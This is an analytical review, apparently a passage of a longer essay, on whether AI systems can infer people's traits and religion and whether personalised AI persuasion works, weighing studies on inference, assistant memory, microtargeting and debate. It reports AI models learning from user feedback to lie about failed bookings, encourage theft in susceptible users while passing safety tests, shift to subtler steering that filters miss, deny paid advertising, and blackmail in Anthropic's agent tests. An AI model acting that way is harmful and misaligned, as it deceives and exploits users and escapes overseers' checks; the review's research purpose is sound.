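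## Whether AI systems can learn a person's history and would use it unprompted

An AI system that can persuade people without a profile may still acquire one. Being able to acquire a profile doesn't mean it would use it to influence anyone. For example, a system might work out an operator's religion when a researcher asks it to, but never do so in ordinary work. Most experiments on this ability instruct a model to profile somebody, so they can't show what it would do without the instruction.

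An AI system can build a profile of a person in three ways: the person tells it about themselves, it infers facts from their ordinary writing, and it keeps what it learned in earlier sessions. The first is the simplest. For example, an operator who asks for help with a eulogy for her father has told the system that he died, and possibly something about her church.

### Inferring facts from ordinary writing

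People also reveal facts about themselves without meaning to. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who wrote a complaint about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

The researchers gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess 85.5% of the time and the correct answer among its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex, at 97.8%, and least accurate on income, at 62.5%. It cost about a hundredth as much as human readers. Accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66% for the largest. These models are now old, and current systems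 can probably do better.

The 85.5% is GPT-4's accuracy on facts that a human reader had already identified with reasonable confidence, using comments from 381 forums likely to contain personal details. There were 1,066 such facts, or about two of the eight attributes per person, so the result does not show that GPT-4 could discover most facts about most people. The human readings also served as the answer key, so nobody checked the answers with the Reddit users.

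Religion was not one of the eight attributes. Any test of it would need to compare the system's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common religion. In a country where 70% of people are Christian, a system that always answers "Christian" is right 70% of the time without using any information about the individual.

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that models can detect political signals even in conversations about general subjects. It also notes that small preferences, such as choosing brewed tea over a latte, often correlate with private characteristics, including religion. Each preference is weak evidence, but a system that works with someone every day could collect many of them.

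A system may also be able to learn about an operator from what she writes outside work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to real identities, or to each other, better than older methods could. An operator who never mentions her faith to colleagues may have written about it for years under a username. A system with web access might be able to link that username to her, but it would have to search for the connection.

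Messages about work can also contain very little to infer from. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), people rated a chatbot's guesses about their politics. One sample answer called the user pragmatic and linked traits such as care over data accuracy to a centrist mindset. Another declined to guess because the user had mentioned nothing political. The first description could fit many people, and a chatbot might give a similar one of an operator who only discusses error logs.

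A chatbot can also try to draw facts out of people. Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to be an engaging conversation partner while secretly finding out each user's location, age and sex. GPT-4 also played the users, under instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time, though real people might give away more or less.

#### A chatbot with hidden adverts

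Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested profiling on real people in *GenAI Advertising*. They recruited 179 participants for what they described as a study of chatbot personality. Participants used a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, typing a median of 20 queries in a session of about 30 minutes. In the advertising versions, the system inferred the person's demographics, interests and personality from the chat and worked product recommendations into its replies.

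When the system correctly guessed one participant's education, they replied "you're psychic!" Another found the profile "creepy", though not completely accurate. About half of the people shown adverts labelled "Sponsored" did not notice the label. With GPT-4o, participants rated the chatbot with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than the one without adverts, and some mistook the advertising links for references. One participant complained that the chatbot had at first denied being paid to advertise. Such a denial would be manipulation by deception, regardless of how well the advert matched the person.

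The experiment can't show that the profiles made the adverts more effective, because it didn't test untargeted adverts. The system chose from ten products for whatever topic the person was discussing, so the topic may explain much of how well the adverts suited people. The researchers had also told the chatbot to profile people and advertise to them. The experiment is good evidence that a system can assemble a profile quickly, but not that it would do so without being told to.

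### What assistants remember

An AI assistant with memory can keep a lasting record of something a user mentions in passing. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) lists seven assistants with long-term memory, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Memory is on by default in all of them except Mistral's. The paper distinguishes persistent memory, a collection of facts the assistant has saved about the user, from chat-history memory, which lets the assistant draw on earlier conversations. The companies don't publish the details of how they build either one.

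In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues audited ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Replika. They invented people with personal details unusual enough to distinguish a stored fact from a lucky guess, mentioned those details in conversations, and later questioned the assistants to see what they had kept. The assistants had stored information including demographics, family relationships and health. The memory that users could inspect contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored, and some information survived deletion in all five.

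An operator could add to her profile by pasting in somebody else's text. When researchers pasted in documents containing phrases such as "remember" and then asked for help with an unrelated task, Copilot stored 25% more personal information, and Claude 15% more, than after ordinary conversations.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. The users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the entries, and ChatGPT had created the rest unprompted. About half of all the entries contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. That could be more useful to a persuader than somebody's age or postcode.

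According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's rules forbid ChatGPT to save sensitive data, including religion and health, unless the user asks. Yet 54% of participants had at least one saved entry in the special categories of European data protection law, which include health and religious belief. Health was the most common category, with entries for 35% of participants. The rule therefore failed fairly often for health, which is a reason to doubt that it works for religion, although the health figures don't show how often ChatGPT saves religious information.

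These percentages are approximate. GPT-4o labelled the entries, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with the human annotators 74% of the time on average. The researchers identified users' requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests that were worded differently.

Both studies concern assistants that anyone can sign up for. An employer might turn off memory in the system its operators use. But a workplace system may have access to calendars, email and shared files, so it could learn of a bereavement from a leave request even if it stored no conversations.

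### Models that learned to single out susceptible users

Training can give a model harmful habits that nobody asked for. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what might happen if a company trained a chatbot to win its users' approval, for example through a thumbs-up button.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. It held conversations with simulated users, and a second language model scored its replies from the user's point of view. The researchers then trained the model on the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the process. They never told it to manipulate anyone.

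Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. The simulated users couldn't see the tool and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage addictions and theft in users who rewarded encouragement. It told a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to take medicines from work and sell them was clever.

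In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad replies. In a later version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users did. A short memory file described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and everyone else as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

Such a model would be hard to catch. If 2% of conversations are with susceptible users, someone who read 50 at random would have about a 36% chance of seeing none of them (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user) found no difference between this model and the original.

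#### Red, blue and no profile at all

A file that describes a user as gullible seems to make it easy for the model to pick whom to target, so Williams and colleagues tried other signals. In one version, half the users were susceptible, and their files differed from the others only in saying that they liked red instead of blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the files described susceptible users as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more cautious.

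In another version, the two groups looked identical at the start, and the model had to find out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. Adapting during the conversation was less precise than using a profile but still worked most of the time.

The colours suggest how religion could affect a model's replies without anybody intending it. If members of one faith rewarded a certain kind of bad reply more often, training could teach a model to give them more of those replies. The model would need only the correlation, not an understanding of what the faith means to its members. This would be fairly crude tailoring, because it only sorts people into those who get the bad replies and those who don't. People who worry about operators usually fear something more elaborate,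 such as an argument built around one person's beliefs.

#### Which fixes worked

None of the fixes the researchers tried worked in every setting. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up 75% of it, the model's harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. Its scores on the standard tests improved, so it looked safer than it was.

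They then used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by casting doubt on their travel plans. The filter struggled to recognise this gentler form of steering, even though it had been told to look for deception.

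The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiments can't show how many real people would. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority would be enough, and the 2% result supports them if such a minority exists. They also point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will score its answer. An operator who rates the same system's work every day is more like a user in this respect.

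### Blackmail in a constructed test

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran simulated scenarios in which AI models worked as semi-autonomous agents. In one, a model used an executive's private life as leverage to try to stop an imminent action. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces parts of Anthropic's account. When they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals, models from every major provider that Anthropic tested were at least somewhat willing to do harmful things such as blackmail and corporate espionage.

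The test is relevant to whether AI systems are inclined to use a person's history against them, because the models chose to blackmail someone with a private fact without being instructed to.

But blackmail is coercion, so the test provides little evidence about tailored arguments. Blackmail also requires a secret, and most people's religion isn't one. A threat of exposure might work on someone who has left a faith and hidden this from their family, but not on an operator who goes to mass every week.

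Anthropic's researchers also supplied the obstacle, the imminent action and the compromising information, which made blackmail an obvious option. How often a model blackmails someone in such a scenario is a poor guide to how often it would in an office, where most private facts are irrelevant to the decision at hand. At the time, Anthropic said it knew of no real-world case involving its own models or anyone else's.

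### How often a model tries and how often it succeeds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI system tries to manipulate people separately from how often its attempts succeed. The first doesn't necessarily predict the second. The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro.

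Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and discussed it with an AI model for at least five turns. The model had a hidden goal of moving them towards a particular answer. In one condition, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information on cards. Afterwards, the researchers checked whether people had changed their views and whether they would act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

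A language model measured attempts at manipulation by searching the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal of persuading. The second figure is more relevant to the model's inclination to manipulate, although the model was still told to persuade. The share of conversations containing at least one technique would be higher. If the techniques were spread randomly across replies, that share would be about 37% for five-reply conversations, but they probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower it.

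Success did not follow the same pattern:

| Subject | Effect of the AI conversations compared with the cards |
|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI conditions changed more views and got more people to sign petitions, with no significant difference between the two conditions |
| Finance | Both changed more views and got more people to invest their bonus. Instructions to manipulate helped only in strengthening views that people already leaned towards |
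| Health | With only a goal, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening views. With instructions to manipulate, it got more people to switch sides |

In the policy conversations, the instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies without significantly changing how many people changed their beliefs. Some techniques may have backfired. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while attacks on outsiders were associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt when people were already resisting.

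The success figures compare conversations with cards, so they don't measure manipulation alone. A conversation can influence people more than a card through honest persuasion, by answering questions and supplying relevant facts. Akbulut and colleagues recognise this and call their measure persuasive efficacy because it includes both honest persuasion and manipulation.

The study leaves highly personalised manipulation to future work. None of its eight techniques involves a person's faith or past as such, so a reply that drew gently on someone's religion would not have counted as attempted manipulation unless it also used something like guilt or fear. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the same approach can work differently on different populations. Tailoring might therefore help, but the results don't show that a different message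 would have worked better in India.

### What would show tailoring to faith or history

None of these experiments tested whether a system shapes its arguments to an operator's faith or history without being asked. Williams and colleagues came nearest, but used simulated users and traits such as a favourite colour. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) examines the related question of whether ChatGPT's answers differ according to the political views it has inferred. Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA don't show whether a system would bring up religion unprompted, because he raised it himself.

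A direct test would give a system a goal that depended on an operator's decision, such as getting access to payment records. Researchers would put a file about the operator where the system could find it, and change only the religion listed in the file between runs. They would not tell the system to use the file, and the operator would not mention religion. Raters who hadn't seen the file would then guess the listed religion from the system's arguments. If the file listed each of two religions in half the runs, raters would be right about half the time when the arguments contained no trace of the religion.

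A higher score would show tailoring, but it might be harmless, since a system could use familiar language out of something like courtesy. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with a decision that didn't affect the system's goal. If the system used religious language mainly when the decision did affect its goal, courtesy would be a poor explanation. The same test would work for personal history, with a bereavement or a former career in place of the religion.

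Evidence from real workplaces would be harder to interpret. An auditor could compare what a system wrote to several operators about the same request, but those operators would differ in their jobs and expertise as well as their beliefs. Even if an engineer and an accountant share a religion, they should get different explanations of the same fault.

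## Experiments with single written messages

Tailoring arguments to an operator's beliefs would make an AI system more dangerous only if the tailored arguments persuaded people better than ordinary ones. The simplest way to test this is to give people different versions of a written message and compare the effects. Readers can't reply, so researchers control everything they see.

### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

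Researchers usually first ask people about traits such as age, politics or personality, then prepare several versions of the same message. A matched version suits the reader's traits, a mismatched version suits someone with different traits, and a generic version isn't aimed at anyone. The researchers assign the versions at random, so the groups should differ only in what they read. They then compare the effects, ideally against a control group that read nothing persuasive.

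Measuring the tailoring gain requires comparing a matched message with a generic one, but many experiments have no generic message. They compare matched messages with mismatched ones, which can make tailoring look far more useful than it is. Suppose a generic message moves readers by 5 points, a matched one by 6, and a mismatched one by only 2, because an argument aimed at somebody else puts them off. The matched message beats the mismatched one by 4 points, but the tailoring gain is only 1 point. The other 3 points arise because the mismatched message does worse than the generic one, a loss the persuader could avoid by sending everyone the generic message.

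In the experiment reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote messages about NATO. Compared with a control group, generic messages moved readers by 8.37 points, messages matched to the reader by 5.62, and mismatched messages by 0.96. The matched messages were almost six times as effective as the mismatched ones, but their effect was 2.75 points smaller than that of the generic ones.

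### Targeted advertising before chatbots

In 2017 Sandra Matz and her colleagues published a field experiment on Facebook with over 3.5 million people. According to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, they predicted users' personalities and showed them adverts to match. They focused on extraversion and openness to experience (roughly, a taste for new ideas and activities). The matched adverts were more persuasive, and the researchers recorded differences in what people bought.

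Few experiments on persuasion are this large or measure real purchases. But Facebook's software selects who sees an advert, and it favours people it predicts will respond. If it showed one advert to keener shoppers, that advert would sell more even if its wording were no better.

Eckles and colleagues raised this problem in a published letter. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz's team agreed that such algorithms could threaten the validity of field studies in general, but thought they were unlikely to explain these results. Their argument has some force, because sending one advert to keener shoppers would make it look better with every audience, whereas personality targeting predicts that extraverts will respond better to one advert and introverts to another. The software could produce that pattern only by sending keener shoppers in each group the matching advert. This is possible, and a properly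 randomised experiment would have ruled it out.

The A/B tests that advertising platforms offer for comparing adverts can have the same problem. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that a platform may deliver each advert to its own optimised mix of users, so the audiences differ as well as the adverts. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) describes a real test in which this happened. It advises companies to keep using these tools if they only want to predict which advert will do best on the same platform under the same conditions. A researcher who wants to know why an advert did better needs a comparison in which the audiences are similar.

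*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) compared targeted political messages with untargeted ones. Hackenburg and Margetts called it the most extensive evaluation at the time, and summarise the result as a significant advantage for targeting that depended on the issue. The benefit varied a good deal between the two main policies, and was smaller in a second experiment that modelled a less common kind of campaign.

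David Rand, one of the researchers, nevertheless told MIT News that "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works". The two statements are compatible because he was talking about very fine targeting. Using several attributes gave no more advantage than using one. MIT Sloan's examples of the combined attributes are ideology, age and moral values.

If the same holds for AI, knowing whether an operator is liberal or conservative might help a system influence her, but also knowing her age might add very little. But these attributes are broad and overlap. A person's ideology is a fair guide to their moral values but almost no guide to whether they have lost a parent.

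### Adverts matched to personality

Matz has since tested messages written by language models, reporting seven experiments with 1,788 people in total in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). In one, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone adverts written by GPT-3, such as one for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted people were, the more they favoured the extravert's advert. The researchers found similar effects for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness.

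GPT-3 could evidently write for a type of person. But the participants were choosing between adverts written for opposite types, and an extravert could prefer the lively advert to the quiet one while finding an untailored advert just as persuasive as the lively one. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their experiments can't separate the benefit of a matched message from the harm of a mismatched one.

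Only their last experiment included generic adverts. They invited back people who had taken a personality test six to nine months earlier, and 297 took part. They picked each person's most unusual trait and had ChatGPT write adverts tailored to it for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike trainers. A person low in conscientiousness might read a Rome advert with the line "who cares about schedules and plans?"

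The researchers first compared ratings of only the first advert each person saw for each product. The tailored Rome advert scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than the generic one, and people who saw it said they would pay $117 more for the trip. The $117 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $5 to $230. When the researchers compared each person's ratings of both adverts, the differences shrank to 0.24 points and $58. For the trainers, the tailored adverts did slightly better on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

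Matz and colleagues suggest that a holiday offers more to personalise than a shoe. But the instructions also differed. ChatGPT received the name of the trait for the Rome adverts and a description of it for the trainers. The description for low conscientiousness was "disorganized and careless", and an advert written for a careless person may not flatter its reader. In the Rome comparison, the one generic advert that the paper prints is about 70 words long, while all three tailored examples have more than 90. If that difference was typical, the extra detail may have produced part of the gain.

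The researchers originally planned to use people's whole personality profiles, but ChatGPT wrote one sentence for each trait instead of imagining a single person who had all of them. They used GPT-3.5, and a current model would probably do better. Still, the gains in this experiment came from tailoring messages to one trait per person, which is much less information than an argument built around somebody's life would use.

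Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested political adverts on British participants. They gave both people and adverts a score for openness, and calculated how far apart the two were:

mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(advert's openness)|

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. A mismatch of 0 is a perfect fit, while a person one standard deviation above average who reads an advert one standard deviation below average has a mismatch of |1 − (−1)| = 2.

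People rated how persuasive they found ten adverts on a five-point scale. With real Facebook adverts, each extra unit of mismatch between advert and person lowered the rating by 0.07 points among 440 people and by 0.08 among about 800. The researchers then had language models rewrite the adverts for people high or low in openness. The effect fell to 0.03 points with ChatGPT and to 0.01 with GPT-3, where it just missed statistical significance. One possible reason is that the real adverts differed in subject as well as style, whereas each rewritten pair made the same case in two styles.

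Simchon and colleagues admit that these effects are small but argue that they add up. In their simulation, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. The simulation counts people as persuaded if their rating of the advert crosses the middle of the scale, which is much easier to achieve than changing a vote. The experiments didn't include a generic advert, so they can't show how many of those 2,490 people a plain message would have persuaded anyway.

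### GPT-4 with and without a profile

Hackenburg and Margetts compared personalised messages with generic ones in an experiment with 8,587 Americans. Participants reported ten facts about themselves, including their age, occupation, party and religious affiliation. GPT-4 then wrote an argument of about 200 words on one of four political issues while they waited. It received between one and nine of the person's real attributes for matched messages, false attributes for mismatched messages, and none for generic messages. A control group read no message.

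| Issue | Matched | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The figures are percentage points of movement compared with the control group. On average, matched messages did 1.37 points worse than generic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.226). The P-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −3.6 to +0.8 points for the gain from tailoring. So the experiment doesn't show that tailoring generally makes messages less effective, but it is fairly strong evidence that this method doesn't produce an average gain of more than about a point. On China and NATO, the matched messages did significantly worse than the generic ones.

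Each additional attribute given to GPT-4 changed the effect by an average of 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero. No attribute, including religious affiliation, was significantly more useful than any other.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may be the ones that appeal to most people. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe, or written to a stereotype. The instructions they gave GPT-4 could also have contributed, since it had to use the reader's attributes without mentioning them or making the tailoring obvious. A secretive persuader would probably do the same, but this rules out open appeals such as "as a fellow Catholic". Even so, readers of matched messages were 3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to think that an AI had written them.

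Teeny and Matz, who had found gains in their own work, warned against treating this result as conclusive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed. They had tested one model with one set of instructions, and expected other experiments to find advantages. But another political study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no evidence that microtargeting worked better than a single generic message. The AI messages in that study shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

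### Phone adverts and false personalisation

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had 400 people each rate one of four short adverts for an invented phone. GPT-3.5 or human writers had written each advert to appeal to people high in openness or in neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions. After reading GPT-3.5's openness advert, people high in openness rated how much they liked the phone at 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.71 for other readers, and said they were more interested in buying it. But readers high in neuroticism gave the neuroticism adverts slightly lower scores than other readers did.

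These figures compare different people reading the same advert, and random assignment can't make those people alike. Someone who enjoys new things may rate any advert for a new phone more highly. Meguellati and colleagues write that people high in openness responded better to these messages than to generic ones, but the experiment had no generic advert.

The paper appeared in December 2025, but this experiment comes from a shorter version published in 2024. The part added since then used recent models, including GPT-5, and 800 people, who preferred the AI's adverts to human ones 59.1% of the time. None of those adverts used any knowledge of the reader, so the result measures how well AI writes for a general audience.

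Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured donations in two experiments, reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*. Americans read six short posts for cancer research charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 had written three of the posts and people had written the other three. Each set of three contained one generic post, one tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one that was falsely personalised.

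The false posts were written for someone very different from the reader. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post written for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely personalised posts raised slightly less. In the second, with 642 people, the average personalised post received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a falsely personalised one. Personalised posts therefore gained 2.6 percentage points over generic ones, or 0.12 standard deviations. This was a 23% increase in donations, equal to about a quarter of a cent.

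Donations to the six posts also came from the same ten cents. If a reader moved a cent from a generic post to a personalised one, the gap between them grew by two cents even though the total donation stayed the same. A charity that sent only personalised posts might therefore see an increase of less than 23%.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the AI. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, but the readers and the human writers were different. The writers in the first experiment were students and graduates trained in behavioural science, who wrote for all sorts of people, while those in the second were members of the public who wrote for people like themselves. Caffier and colleagues think this closer match between writers and readers probably explains the better result, but it could only have improved the human posts. They found no significant difference between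 the AI and the human writers in how much personalisation helped, though an experiment of this size could easily have missed one.

False personalisation made GPT-4.5's posts less convincing in both experiments. In the second, readers rated the falsely personalised posts 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 4.94 for its generic posts and 4.93 for its correctly personalised ones. False personalisation did not significantly reduce the persuasiveness of human-written posts, perhaps because the human writers made less use of the profiles than GPT-4.5 did. Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to use a generic appeal if they doubt their data.

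How much a wrong profile weakens persuasion varies widely between experiments. Hackenburg and Margetts' mismatched messages had about half the average effect of their generic ones. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, a wrong profile reduced donations by only 0.1 percentage points, so even a very unreliable profile would have been worth using. Both experiments made the profile as wrong as possible, though. A system that guesses at an operator's life will more often get some things right and others wrong, which neither experiment tested.

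### Why the results differ

| Study | Traits used | Outcome | Tailoring gain over a generic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Politics, age, moral values | Policy attitudes | A gain that depended on the issue |
| Matz and colleagues, Rome | One personality trait | Rating and stated price | 0.43 points out of 7, and $117 |
| Matz and colleagues, trainers | One personality trait | Rating and stated price | Not significant |
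| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Rating | No generic message |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine personal attributes | Policy attitudes | −1.37 points, not significant |
| Meguellati and colleagues | Openness, neuroticism | Rating and stated intentions | No generic message |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Donations | Not significant |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Donations | 2.6% of a ten-cent bonus |

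The choice of comparison message explains some of the disagreement. Several of the positive results come from experiments that never tested a generic message, so they may reflect badly matched messages being less persuasive than a generic one. But this can't explain all of the disagreement, because the experiments that did test generic messages also disagree with each other.

Outcomes matter as well as ratings, because people who rate an advert as persuasive may only mean that they like it. Simchon and colleagues defend such ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which self-reported persuasion had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, but this means the ratings account for only about a sixth of the variation in them. In one of Matz and colleagues' experiments without a generic message, 320 people each saw one iPhone advert and one political speech. They gave higher ratings to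 messages that fitted them, but were not significantly more willing to spend or donate money. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, by contrast, readers rated GPT-4.5's personalised and generic posts almost equally, but personalised posts overall raised more money.

The type of trait may also matter. Tailoring messages to openness or extraversion had fairly consistent effects, but tailoring them to agreeableness or neuroticism did not. A personality trait gives a writer some idea of what tone to use, whereas a writer who knows only a person's age and occupation has to guess what that person cares about. That could explain why Hackenburg and Margetts' profiles did so little to make GPT-4's messages more persuasive.

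The difference in results could equally come from the subject of the message. Personalised messages showed their clearest gain over a generic one when promoting a weekend in Rome, where one person wants museums and another wants nightlife. Both people would probably find the same facts relevant when judging sanctions on China, as Coppock's work on persuasion would predict. An operator deciding whether a fault justifies wider access is in a position more like judging sanctions than choosing a holiday. None of these experiments tested personality and demographic profiles on the same question, so the effects of trait and subject can't be separated.

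None of these profiles contained an event from anyone's life. On religion, they gave at most an affiliation or a score for religiosity, not what the person believed or why. A single written message also provides no feedback on which points the reader rejects, and Hackenburg and Margetts thought that personalisation might help more in a conversation.

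## Experiments with conversations

A chatbot adapts to what people say even without a profile of them, so experiments with conversations measure only what the profile adds. That gain might be larger than with written messages, because the chatbot has more chances to use the profile, or smaller, because people reveal much of the same information as they talk.

### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

Probably the most widely cited evidence that profiles make AI more persuasive comes from a debating experiment. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person faced either GPT-4 or another participant. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so some people argued for positions they didn't hold. Each debate lasted ten minutes and had an opening, a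 rebuttal and a conclusion.

In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use this information to make its arguments more convincing. They also limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, so it had at most six sentences to tailor to the participant.

People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The main result is the change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent afterwards, compared with debates against a human who had no profile:

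| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with a profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% figure compares a tailored AI with an untailored human, so it does not measure the gain from tailoring. Salvi and colleagues also convert this result from odds into a probability, reporting that tailored GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive.

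#### GPT-4 with and without the profile

The odds ratio was 1.812 for GPT-4 with a profile and 1.219 without one. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.49, so the profile raised the odds by about 49%. Leaving out ties again, GPT-4 with a profile would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without one about 60% of the time.

Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, with a P-value of 0.04, having made the same claim in a 2024 preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explained that they had made a calculation error. The correct P-value is 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval for the profile's effect runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now write that this comparison alone can't conclusively establish that personalisation gave GPT-4 an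 additional advantage.

The corrected result is weak evidence in either direction. The best estimate is still that the profile raised the odds considerably, but the data are compatible with it slightly lowering them or more than doubling them. With 150 debates in each GPT-4 condition, and judging by the width of the interval, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting the profile's effect only if it raised the odds by about 84% or more. It would have needed around 350 debates in each condition to have the same chance of detecting a 49% increase.

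The movement in people's opinions was also fairly small. In the preprint, which covers 820 of the participants, people who debated another human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's side on the five-point scale. Salvi and colleagues suspect that these participants partly persuaded themselves by arguing for the side they were given. People who debated tailored GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards its side. Most of the gap therefore comes from people moving away from their human opponents. An operator considering a system's request usually hasn't just spent four minutes arguing against it, so she might respond differently.

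It is unclear how GPT-4 used the profiles. The researchers compared features such as emotional tone, pronouns and ease of reading, and found no meaningful difference between its tailored and untailored arguments. They suspect GPT-4 chose different points to raise. If so, an auditor who looked only for changes in tone would probably miss the tailoring.

The human debaters did no better with a profile, but they had to read it and work out how to use it within the same time limits. Their result is weak evidence of what a person could do with a week to prepare.

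#### How other papers report the 81%

Some later papers attribute the whole 81% to the profile, or leave out the human baseline. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes the baseline correctly, but infers that personalisation was "crucial" because GPT-4 significantly outperformed humans with it and not without it. This doesn't follow, because one result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them isn't significant.

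Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, describe the result as an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion with personalisation, and use it to decide how many people their own experiment needs. The 81.2% is an increase in the odds, not the probability, and only part of it would come from the profile.

Their experiment compared ways of training a model to persuade, so even the correct figure would have been a poor guide to its results. One relevant finding was that GPT-4's texts on ten political issues, personalised to each reader, changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. Since all the AI-written texts were personalised, the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 would have done better without the profiles.

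*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* cites the 81.2% figure without saying that GPT-4 was compared with human debaters. It uses the figure as evidence that a chatbot can tailor its influence to a person during a conversation, although GPT-4's profiles came from a survey that people completed before the debate. The paper sensibly warns against assuming the effect would be the same size for health advice.

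### Personalisation compared with other methods

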